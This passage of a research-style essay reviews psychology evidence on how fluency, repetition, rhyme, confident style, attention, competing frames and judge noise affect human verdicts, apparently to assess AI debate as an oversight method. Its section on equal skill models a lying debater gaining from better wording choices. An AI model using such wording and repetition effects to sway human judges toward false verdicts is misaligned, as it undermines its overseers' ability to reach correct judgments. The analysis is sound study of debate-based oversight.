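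If ρ is 4 and ε is 2%, the rewording can change the share of judges who accept the claim by at most 8 percentage points. The flip rate could be as high as 16%, because one group of judges might be wrong only under the first wording and another group only under the second. For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, so the share can change by at most 20 points and the flip rate could be as high as 40%.

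These limits apply to an edit of any length, but only if both versions have the same subclaims and support the main claim in the same way. Substituting the synonym meets this requirement, but replacing "most" with "some" does not. The judge must also work out the verdict from the subclaims by a fixed rule, because someone who goes by an overall impression might react to a phrase that doesn't affect any subclaim.

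The limits are of little use when a wording often leads judges to wrong answers. If one version makes judges wrong about a subclaim 30% of the time and ρ is 4, the formula's upper limit on the verdict's error rate is 120%, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Stability also describes an argument only at the true answers to its subclaims. Suppose a claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and 66 really do support it. If misleading summaries make the judge reject 16 of those 66, 50 remain and the verdict is the same. But one more misleading summary would now overturn it, while a judge starting from the true answers would have to reject 17 papers. Only experiments with people can show how large an error a debater's wording can cause.

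## Whether ease of reading and style change what people believe

Printing a sentence in a stronger colour changes none of its words, so by most of those measures it isn't an edit. It can still help decide between the framing psychologists and their critics, who explain many wording effects as reasonable inferences from a speaker's choice of words. Print colour gives no information about whether, for example, a city is in Chile, so if it affects belief, reasonable inference is a poor explanation of that effect.

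Psychologists use the word *fluency* for how easy a statement feels to read or process. Experimenters have varied it with colour, rhyme and repetition.

### Print contrast

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Statements in blue or red were easy to read, while those in green, yellow or light blue were harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

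The effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, give it a *d* of 0.13, roughly a gap of six or seven percentage points when people are evenly divided. The results of later experiments they list varied widely. One found no overall effect of a hard-to-read graphic style, another found a *d* of 0.51 for contrast, and a third found values from 1.09 to 1.65. The third probably found larger effects because it had first trained people to treat colour as a clue to truth.

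The newest study, Aktepe and Heck's *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (2025), reports two online experiments based on the one that had found 0.51. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but they didn't believe them more. A sudden switch from pale to strong print, which should have made the ease more noticeable, had no effect either. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

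Contrast is therefore weak support for the framing psychologists. Whoever runs a debate can also easily remove differences in contrast by printing both sides in the same colour and font, but debaters control rhyme and repetition.

### Rhyming sayings

In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) replaced one rhyming word with a synonym in each of 30 unfamiliar sayings. "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read ten sayings that rhymed and twenty that didn't, and rated how accurately each described human behaviour.

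| | Rhyming original | First rhyming word replaced | Second rhyming word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 to 9) | 6.38 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Ease of understanding (1 to 9) | 7.06 | 6.83 | 7.11 |

Replacing one word lowered the accuracy rating by more than a point. All 60 students said that rhyming sayings were no more accurate than non-rhyming ones, so they were either unaware of the effect or unwilling to admit it.

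The edits changed more than the rhyme, however. The originals came from dictionaries of proverbs, and some of the replacements are clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners". Others arguably change the meaning, as when "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency". Twenty students had checked the pairs beforehand and seen no difference in meaning, but a reader might still sense which version was the real proverb. Some people would regard a saying's survival as modest evidence that it is true.

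In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers cautioned people to distinguish a saying's form from its content. A later experiment supports part of the original finding. In *Rhyme as reason*, Blohm recorded the eye movements of 54 readers as they read Dutch couplets with and without rhyme. Readers rated the rhyming couplets as more meaningful, but Blohm did not ask them how accurate the couplets were.

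McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that rhyme also worked in the murder trial of O. J. Simpson, whose lawyer told the jury, "If the gloves don't fit, you must acquit." That can't be tested, because the jury had much else to consider and the trial can't be repeated with different wording. The experiments used sayings too vague to prove or disprove, so rhyme probably had more influence on them than it would have on a claim about a filter trial.

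### Repeated statements

Researchers have studied repetition far more. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of statements on a second list, which mixes some of the earlier statements with new ones. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, distinguished two ways to measure the effect of repetition. Researchers can compare ratings of the same statement at the first and second reading, or compare ratings of repeated and new statements.

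*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier review covered 51 studies and found a *d* of 0.39 by the first method and 0.53 by the second. The new review covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for publication bias, its average effect was a *g* of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where *g* is a version of *d* adjusted for small samples. If people were evenly divided overall, 0.37 would mean that about 59% accepted a repeated statement and 41% a new one.

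The next table shows how the average varied.

| Condition | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People first read the statements passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 23 points |
| People first did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 21 points |
| People first judged whether they were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 5 points |
| Repetition in the same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 18 points |
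| Repetition in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 30 points |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 8 points |
| Opinion-based claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 23 points |

The third row is the most relevant to debate, because judges know from the start that they must decide what is true. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same pattern with advertising claims, whose source has an obvious interest in persuading people. Repetition made the claims more believable, but not when people were focusing on accuracy. A general warning does much less. In the review by Ye and colleagues, the effect was about the same size whether or not researchers had told people that some statements might be false.

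Repetition in different words worked at least as well as repetition in the same words, though the difference was not statistically significant and the estimate for different words comes from only 16 results. Still, a debater would apparently lose nothing by rewording a point each time they repeat it.

### Whether ease is a reasonable sign of truth

Reber and Schwarz proposed that an easily read statement feels familiar, so people suppose that they have heard it before and that it is probably true. Silva and colleagues cite some supporting evidence that people rate statements as truer when they think they have seen them before, whether or not they have.

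The account fits the evidence on rhyme less well. The students found the rhyming sayings no easier to understand, and Blohm's readers did not read rhyming couplets faster in general, although differences in how long they spent on the rhyming words accounted for part of the difference in ratings. For repetition, Ye and colleagues describe another possible explanation, that a second reading strengthens the links between ideas in memory. Since those links depend on meaning, this would explain why repeating a claim has an effect even when the wording changes.

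Ease may also be a sensible guide to truth in daily life. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many false ones. Suppose ten people say when a bridge opened. Four know the year, and the other six guess six different years. The true year comes up four times and each wrong year once, so a listener who believes the most familiar answer will be right even though most speakers were wrong. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar argument with a formal model, in which believing repeated statements more makes beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth.

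If people have learned this rule from experience, different experience should change it. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by having people judge easy statements and telling them whether they were right. The true statements were always in pale print and the false ones in strong print. People then judged unfamiliar statements without feedback, and they trusted the pale ones more. They also trusted new statements more than repeated ones, although the training involved only colour.

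Silva and colleagues repeated the training with 45 students and found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between contrast and truth. In a second experiment that varied colour and repetition together, what people had learned about colour did not carry over to repetition. The researchers had expected such differences because repetition, unlike high-contrast print, tends to accompany truth outside the laboratory.

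This reply answers the critics well on repetition but only partly on print contrast. Trusting statements that are easy to take in may be a good general rule, but pale ink is still irrelevant to whether a particular statement is true. The rule also fails when the speaker controls how easy a statement is to take in. A debater can repeat a false claim as easily as a true one, so hearing a claim three times from the same debater is no better evidence than hearing it once.

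### Hard-to-read fonts and reasoning

If easy reading encourages people to accept what they read, difficult reading might make them stop and think, as Adam Alter and colleagues claimed in 2007. As Save My Exams' *Key Study* describes, they gave 40 Princeton students a short reasoning test in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat costs $1 more than a ball, and together they cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font did better.

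The result did not hold up in later studies. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. The average scores were 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to the Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The hard font slowed people down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found no benefit at any level of ability or in any setting. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

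A debate organiser therefore has no reason to make the text harder to read in the hope of getting more careful verdicts. The failure also weakens the broader theory that people take difficulty as a signal to think harder. It has little bearing on the effect of repetition, which is supported by separate evidence.

### How people rate AI-written text

People who rate AI-written text often judge whole paragraphs, which makes their task closer to a debate judge's. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident style hides errors. They told several language models, all now outdated, to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of people marked errors in the answers, a second rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they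 were.

The instructions might have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the number of errors that readers reported could not show by itself whether style had affected their judgment. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error and compared their counts with the readers'. Readers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer.

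This is reasonable evidence that confidence makes errors harder to notice, but it does not isolate style, since the models wrote new answers for each instruction. When told to sound uncertain about making sloe gin, one model said that it didn't know much about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, and the models refused to answer 24% of the time when told to sound uncertain, compared with 3.5% normally. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison and acknowledge that their own error counts were not strictly unbiased.

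Complex language did not have the same effect. Readers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. In this experiment, technical vocabulary did not lead readers to trust the answers too much.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, which is much larger than the effects of most message features in persuasion research. But this doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. A separate check suggests that a general impression can affect judgments of fact. When Hosking and colleagues paired a question with an answer to a different one, readers marked the answer as containing more factual errors, even though they were told to judge its truth independently of the question.

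Unlike print colour, a speaker's confidence can carry information. An engineer who says "the filter works" probably has better evidence than one who says "the filter may work", so it is sensible to trust the first more if both are neutral. Softening a statement also changes what it asserts, so it is difficult to vary assertiveness while keeping the content fixed.

Length raises the same difficulty because a longer text usually contains more claims. In the detective experiment, for example, the longer speeches included an extra reason.

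### When the reader also has an argument to weigh

Repetition is the only one of these effects that many studies have established. Its average effect of 18 points comes mostly from isolated statements that people could not check and that researchers chose because people would be unsure about them. An argument gives readers other grounds for a verdict, so presentation should matter less.

Suppose that repeating a claim raises the share of judges who accept it from 41% to 59%, which roughly doubles the odds of acceptance. If a strong argument had already convinced 90% of the judges, doubling the odds would raise the share only to about 95%, a gain of 5 points instead of 18. Doubling the odds would also add few points if almost none of the judges accepted the claim at first. This fits Ye and colleagues' observation that repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

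That calculation assumes repetition changes the odds by as much when people are reading an argument. The results for people who judged truth from the start suggest it changes them less. Their 5-point gap, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 11 points, is probably a better starting estimate for a debate judge than 18. If 90% of judges already accept the claim, the same change in odds would add less than 2 points.

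## Whether close attention and an opposing argument reduce wording effects

Repetition makes a statement more believable, but much less so among people who judge its truth from the start. Debate judges do this too, and they also hear an opponent argue for the other verdict. Both close attention and opposition could make verdicts less sensitive to wording, the first by changing what a judge responds to and the second by adding another set of carefully chosen words.

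### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the *elaboration likelihood model* to explain when people weigh arguments. Elaboration means how closely someone examines the arguments in a message, according to the 1986 definition that TheorizeIt quotes. People who are both motivated and able to think about a message take the *central route*, and their opinion depends mostly on the quality of the arguments. Everyone else takes the *peripheral route* and relies on cues such as how long the message is or how prestigious the speaker seems.

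Under this model, closer attention makes a judge less sensitive to some edits and more sensitive to others. A judge who starts reading the filter argument more closely should react less when "examined" becomes "inspected", but more when "most of the engineers" becomes "some of the engineers". An experimenter who averaged over both edits might find that attention made no difference, even if the model were right.

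The model also requires ability, which could be a problem for debate because debate is meant for questions that the judge could not answer alone. A highly motivated judge who can't follow the argument may still have to rely on who sounds more confident.

### An experiment about exams

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who took part for extra credit in a psychology course. The students listened to a speech arguing that the university should make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. They thought they were rating its quality for a campus radio station. The experiment varied three factors:

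- **Personal stake.** The change would take effect either the next year or in ten years, long after these students had left.
- **Argument quality.** The strong speech relied on statistics and other data, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a fall in test scores elsewhere. The weak speech relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both speeches had eight arguments and were equally long.
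- **Source.** The speech was based on a report by either a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

The table gives the students' average attitude towards the exam. The units are roughly standard deviations, and higher numbers are more favourable.

| | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
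|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised the average by 1.1 units compared with weak ones, and the prestigious source raised it by only 0.1. Among the others, the arguments made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7.

The pattern fits the model well, but each average comes from only about 18 students. The change in the source's influence was barely statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published results suggests it could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 1.2 units.

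Students with a personal stake did not remember more of the arguments than other students did, and the number of arguments students remembered did not predict how much they agreed with the speech. Testing whether judges can recall a debate may therefore reveal little about whether they weighed the arguments.

### From the speaker's prestige to the wording

Petty and colleagues varied the source of the speech, not its wording. The model predicts that a pleasing phrase would also matter less to attentive listeners, but this experiment doesn't test that.

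In related experiments, Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments in a message and how likeable the speaker was. The number of arguments affected only readers with a high stake in the issue, who were more persuaded by six than by two. The speaker's likeability affected only readers with a low stake.

Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can be a cue, since a listener can notice that a speech has many arguments without considering any of them. This matters for the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the longer speeches added a second reason to suspect someone. Close attention might keep length alone from swaying a judge but increase the effect of the added reason, even if that reason were bad.

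In another pair of experiments, reported in *personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience*, people watched a conversation between two speakers, one of whom was more visually prominent. People with a strong personal interest in the issue weighed the arguments regardless of which speaker stood out. Those with less interest tended to give ratings without much thought. A two-person conversation resembles a debate, but visual prominence is even less like wording than prestige is.

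In the most relevant result, Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker found that rhetorical questions made people with a low stake think more about a message, but disrupted the thinking of people with a high stake. Changing a statement into a question can therefore interfere with the careful reading that is supposed to protect the judge from wording effects. These opposite effects may also help explain why rhetorical questions had a small average effect in the meta-analyses that O'Keefe and Hoeken collected.

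### How well the pattern holds up

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled the early experiments and found that the effect of involvement depended on why people cared about the issue. They distinguished three reasons: the issue touched on their values, it affected their own prospects, or they expected to have to present their opinion to others. The next table shows how much more (or less) a message persuaded highly involved people than less involved ones, as a standardised mean difference *d*.

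| Why people cared | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Their values | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Their own prospects | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| The impression they would make | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Only the second row matches the model's prediction. If people were otherwise evenly divided, having something to gain or lose would raise acceptance of a strong argument by about 15 percentage points and lower acceptance of a weak one by about 13. People whose values were involved resisted both kinds of argument, but resisted strong ones less. A judge who cares deeply about abortion, for example, might read a debate about it closely and still be hard to persuade with good evidence.

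The second row also has a serious weakness. The predicted pattern came from experiments by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues, and from one similar study by researchers whom Johnson and Eagly placed in the same group. In other researchers' experiments, the average effect of involvement did not differ significantly from zero for either strong or weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly checked whether the first group had used a larger contrast between strong and weak arguments. It had not, and they could not find another explanation for the difference.

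Later evidence is more favourable. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. It also describes a 1983 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann, in which people read an advertisement for a fictitious product. Those who expected to soon choose a product of that kind responded to the quality of the claims, and the rest responded to whether a celebrity endorsed it. Attention probably makes people rely more on the arguments, but the 1981 results are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

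Knowledge of the subject could help or hinder this shift. Petty and colleagues suggest that people who have already thought about an issue find it easier to evaluate an argument. However, the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* proposes that a personal stake makes people weigh arguments evenly only when they have few existing beliefs about the topic. Its two experiments gave some support to the idea that a stake can make people read even-handedly. A debate judge with no background in the subject may therefore be less biased but also less able to spot a bad argument.

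### Whether "strong" arguments are good arguments

Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a set that had produced mostly favourable thoughts in earlier participants, and their weak ones from a set that had produced mostly objections. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe and others have criticised this method because it defines a strong argument as one that people like when they think about it, so we should expect people who think about it to be persuaded.

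One reply is that the circularity affects only part of the result. Selecting arguments this way does not guarantee that inattentive people will respond less to them or rely more on the speaker's prestige. Researchers can still use the method to gauge how much people are thinking about a message, even if it doesn't explain what makes an argument good.

Researchers have also looked for ways to judge whether an argument is weak without first finding out whom it persuades. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) discusses a method by Schellens and Verhoeven that sorts arguments into types and supplies critical questions for judging arguments of each type. If someone argues that A explains B, for instance, one question is whether there are reasons to doubt that B happened.

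Researchers who applied independent standards to the actual messages got mixed results. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* found that some "weak" arguments promised less attractive consequences than the strong ones, while others mentioned consequences irrelevant to the participants. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, likewise concluded that these experiments had confounded the strength of an argument with the desirability of its claims.

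That confusion matters more in a debate than in an advertisement. Suppose one argument for the town's filter is that it removes lead, another is that it improves the taste of tea, and the evidence for both is equally good. The first is a better reason to buy the filter, but it is no more likely to be true. Experiments that rely on such differences show that attentive people respond to an argument's content, but not that they can tell true claims from false ones.

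The speeches about exams are less open to this objection, since test results from several universities are better evidence than the career of one friend. But the strong arguments were also very obviously better than the weak ones. On an 11-point scale, students rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 and the weak ones at 4.5. Arguments in a debate between two skilled systems would rarely differ so obviously.

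### Payment, warnings and written reasons

Someone who runs debates can't give every judge a personal stake in the question, but could pay for correct verdicts. In the detective experiment, the rewritten speeches moved verdicts despite the 50-cent bonus. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group without the bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus reduced the effect.

Larger payments may not reduce wording effects much. Money can motivate a judge to try harder, but it can't supply the knowledge needed to evaluate a technical claim. It also gives a judge no reason to ignore wording that seems informative. A judge who takes "failed in 10 of 100 homes" as a hint that other filters do better may look for such hints more carefully when a correct verdict pays more.

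Warnings seem to work better when they tell people what to disregard. Cautioning people about a saying's form weakened the effect of rhyme, whereas a general warning about false statements did little to reduce the effect of repetition. A debate organiser could give a similarly specific warning about jargon or repetition, but would have to know in advance which features the debaters would exploit.

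Asking judges to justify their verdicts could backfire in another way, by making them less sensitive to evidence as well as to wording. The third row of Johnson and Eagly's table includes experiments in which people expected an interview or discussion about the issue. That expectation made them slightly less persuaded by both strong and weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly suggest that people who expect an audience prefer a moderate position they can easily defend.

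These experiments involved only nine comparisons, and writing down reasons in private differs from facing an interviewer. Timing probably matters too, because a judge who must list the important subclaims before reaching a verdict has to consider each one, whereas a judge who explains a verdict afterwards can choose reasons to fit it.

Using several judges may also make each one less attentive. Petty and colleagues list the number of people responsible for evaluating a message among the factors that could affect how much each person thinks about it. A judge who knows that nine others are voting on the same debate may leave the careful thinking to them. Combining verdicts would still reduce random errors, but each verdict might depend more on cues.

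### When people hear both frames

In politics, people usually hear an issue described in more than one way. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), with experiments on adults and college students. In one experiment, participants read about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some read that it would preserve open space, some that it would impose economic costs, and others read combinations of these and other arguments.

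Competition between frames changed their effects but did not eliminate them. Two strong frames largely cancelled each other out, but when a strong frame was set against a weak one, the strong frame tended to have more influence. The quality of a frame also mattered more than how often people encountered it.

This was emphasis framing, because open space and economic costs are separate reasons. The results are therefore better evidence about debaters choosing which subclaims to stress than about debaters choosing between synonyms.

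Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium effects on attitudes and emotions overall, small effects in the more realistic studies with competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour. By convention, a medium effect is a *d* of about 0.5 and a small one about 0.2. If people were evenly divided between two answers, these would be gaps of roughly 24 and 10 percentage points.

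The smaller effects under competition have two possible explanations. Hearing both sides may make people think harder, so that each frame has less influence. Or each frame may have as much influence as before, but in opposite directions. Only the first would protect judges from a debater who was much better than their opponent at choosing words.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing one side's wording both with no opponent and with an opponent whose wording stays the same. Suppose a positive description of the filter trial raises support by 10 points when judges read only that side. If it raises support by only 4 points when an opponent is present, the opponent has made judges more resistant to the wording, whereas another 10-point rise would mean the opponent has not.

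The detective experiment measured the shift with an opponent present but did not test the same speeches without one, so it cannot isolate the opponent's effect. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the faulty reasoning. A live opponent might have reduced the shift further.

An opponent can answer a slanted description with a complete one rather than another slanted one, for example by saying that the water stayed clean in 90 homes and did not stay clean in 10. Complete descriptions weaken the framing effect in the disease problem. The opponent could also say how other filters perform, so the judge need not infer this from the wording. Either reply would help even a judge who had never noticed the slant.

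### Why equal skill matters

If both debaters choose their wording to win, the effect on the average verdict depends on the difference between their gains. The table shows the case where a liar is better at choosing words than an honest opponent, on the assumption that one effect can be subtracted from the other.

| | Liar's gain | Honest debater's gain | Liar's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |
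| Unequal skill | 10 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| Unequal skill, both improve by half | 15 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| Unequal skill, judge half as responsive | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |

Training both debaters equally hard does not necessarily help. In the third row, both improve by the same proportion and the liar's advantage grows. Making the judge less responsive to wording reduces that advantage while the debaters remain unequal, so close attention can help even when an opponent is present. The honest debater would have the advantage if they were more skilled than the liar, which might happen if true claims are easier to phrase convincingly.

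Having two copies of the same AI system debate each other equalises skill, but the same skill may help one side more than the other. In the detective experiment, only the second speaker seemed to gain from rewriting. If that was not due to chance, giving both sides the same rewriting would favour whoever spoke second. Similarly, a rarer negative description may influence the judge more than the usual positive one.

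Wording effects that cancel out on average can still change individual verdicts. If each side's phrasing sways 10 different judges in 100, the overall split stays the same, but a person who relied on a single judge would have a one in five chance of getting a verdict that the wording had changed.

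## How much verdicts vary when nothing has been changed

Some verdicts that differ between two wordings would have differed even if the wording had stayed the same. A judge who reads the same filter argument on Monday and on Friday may reach different verdicts. If an experimenter had changed "examined" to "inspected" between the two readings, they might wrongly attribute the difference to the new word.

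### Bias and noise

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, compares judgment to target shooting. A team is biased if its shots all land to one side of the bullseye, and noisy if they scatter widely. The book argues that much of the disagreement between professionals is noise. According to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, people rarely discuss noise because it is visible only in statistics, not in a single case.

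Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance, and that the rest is noise. Some of that noise may be reasonable, because two managers often see different parts of a person's work. Disagreement among debate judges is harder to justify, because they all read the same text.

Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish three types of noise, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates with these examples:

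- **Level noise** is variation in people's average judgments. Some court judges give bank robbers longer sentences than others do.
- **Stable pattern noise** is variation in how people respond to particular cases, apart from their general severity. Two insurance underwriters may charge the same on average but disagree about one policy.
- **Occasion noise** is variation in one person's judgments of the same case. A radiologist may read a mammogram differently on different days.

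Suppose three judges read three arguments, each for a different town's water filter, and read them again a month later. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that each judge assigned to each argument's main claim at the first and second readings.

| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 86, 78 | 52, 60 | 34, 26 | 56 |
| Judge B | 66, 74 | 48, 40 | 40, 32 | 50 |
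| Judge C | 62, 54 | 46, 54 | 20, 28 | 44 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The bottom row is not noise, because the arguments may differ in quality. The rest of the variance splits as follows:

1. **Level noise.** The judges' averages are 6 points above, equal to and 6 points below the overall average. The variance is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24.
2. **Stable pattern noise.** Judge A's average is 6 points above the overall average. The three judges average 70 for argument 1, so we would expect Judge A to average 76 for it, but the figure is 82. Six of the nine combinations of judge and argument have an unexplained gap of 6 points and the other three have none. The variance is 6 × 36/9 = 24.
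3. **Occasion noise.** Every reading is 4 points from that judge's own average for the argument, so the variance is 16.

The total variance is 64, so the standard deviation is 8 points. Occasion noise accounts for a quarter of the variance. In a real study, an average of two readings would still contain some occasion noise, and researchers would have to correct for it before estimating the other two types.

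If these judges had to answer yes or no, only Judge C's verdict on argument 2 would change.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Suppose a judge accepts an argument with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier verdicts. The chance of accepting it first and rejecting it later is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the opposite order is the same. The judge therefore gives two different verdicts with probability

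2*p*(1 − *p*).

If a judge accepts an argument with probability *p* on each independent reading, the chance that two readings give different verdicts is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 32% when it is 0.8, and 18% when it is 0.9.

A flip rate measured after an edit is therefore not enough to show that the edit changed verdicts. If 18% of judges change their verdict when "examined" becomes "inspected", the synonym may have had no effect. The experimenter also needs the flip rate of judges who read the identical text twice. A later section explains how to subtract it.

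### Studies that asked people twice

Several research groups have measured this baseline, though not for debates. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after their first test. Each examiner unknowingly re-examined 25 pairs of prints and judged each pair to be from the same finger, from different fingers or inconclusive.

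In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then asked the same questions about a week later with the characters' names changed.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, studied surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, with randomly assigned features. They reran eight published experiments and had respondents repeat their first choice after making four others, with the left and right profiles swapped. Jenke and King used similar repeats in 53 surveys.

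*Correction as Annotation* (2026) compares the grammatical labels its author gave, weeks or months apart, to the same or nearly the same phrases in medieval Latin documents.

| Judgment | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latin grammar, *Correction as Annotation* | Weeks or months | 99–100% |
| Ordinary political questions, Clayton and colleagues | About a week | 87–97% |
| Prints from the same finger, Ulery and colleagues | Seven months | 90% |
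| Prints from different fingers, Ulery and colleagues | Seven months | 86% |
| Moral dilemmas (did not switch sides), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 6–8 days | 86% |
| Choice between profiles, Clayton and colleagues | About a week | 80% |
| Choice between profiles, Clayton and colleagues | Moments | 73–81% |
| Two-way choices, Jenke and King | Moments | 77% |

People guessing at random between two answers would agree with themselves half the time, so 77% is just over halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. The choice between profiles is probably the closest to a debate verdict, because people must weigh several considerations against each other.

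The fingerprint examiners changed their minds mostly about borderline cases. In the first test, they had all agreed on whether to declare a match for 257 of 389 same-finger pairs. In the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on only 2 of these pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated as easy or medium, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult. Of 265 correct matches, examiners later attributed only 9 to different fingers and called another 20 inconclusive.

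The variation also appeared quickly. Examiners judging whether a print was clear enough to identify someone repeated 92.2% of their decisions when retested within days and 89.7% after seven months.

Later fingerprint research has focused on differences between examiners. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute some of these differences to individual thresholds for reaching a conclusion, which is a form of level noise. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe a newer test of 156 examiners with 100 pairs each. That test measured accuracy and agreement between examiners, so the 2012 retest is more useful for judging how often examiners contradict themselves.

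In the moral dilemmas, people changed 49% of their ratings on the seven-point scale. They switched sides in 14% of cases (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma) and moved onto or off the neutral midpoint in another 11%. The switching was spread across many participants, since 54% switched sides at least once but only about 5% did so on three or more dilemmas. So in a framing experiment where people see two versions a week apart, many answers would change even if the frame had no effect.

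Clayton and colleagues also calculate how random errors affect an average shift. If a share τ of choices fail to match people's real preferences, two answers agree with probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). Agreement of 75% implies that τ is about 15%. Such errors multiply any difference between two groups by 1 − 2τ, so with τ at 15%, an edit that changed the preferences of 10 judges in 100 would appear to change only about 7. The relevant figure for a debater trying to win verdicts is 7, because verdicts given in error still count.

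### People who label texts

Researchers who build datasets often ask annotators to label some items twice. The Latin labels were highly consistent, partly because grammar has explicit rules and the documents repeat stock phrases. *Correction as Annotation* treats the consistency figures as an upper limit for the whole collection.

Ratings that depend more on opinion vary more. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question. The researchers consider this highly stable, but an average change of 0.25 could mean that one rating in four moved by a whole point. Different annotators agreed only moderately about meaning (a correlation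 of 0.45) and more about form (0.69).

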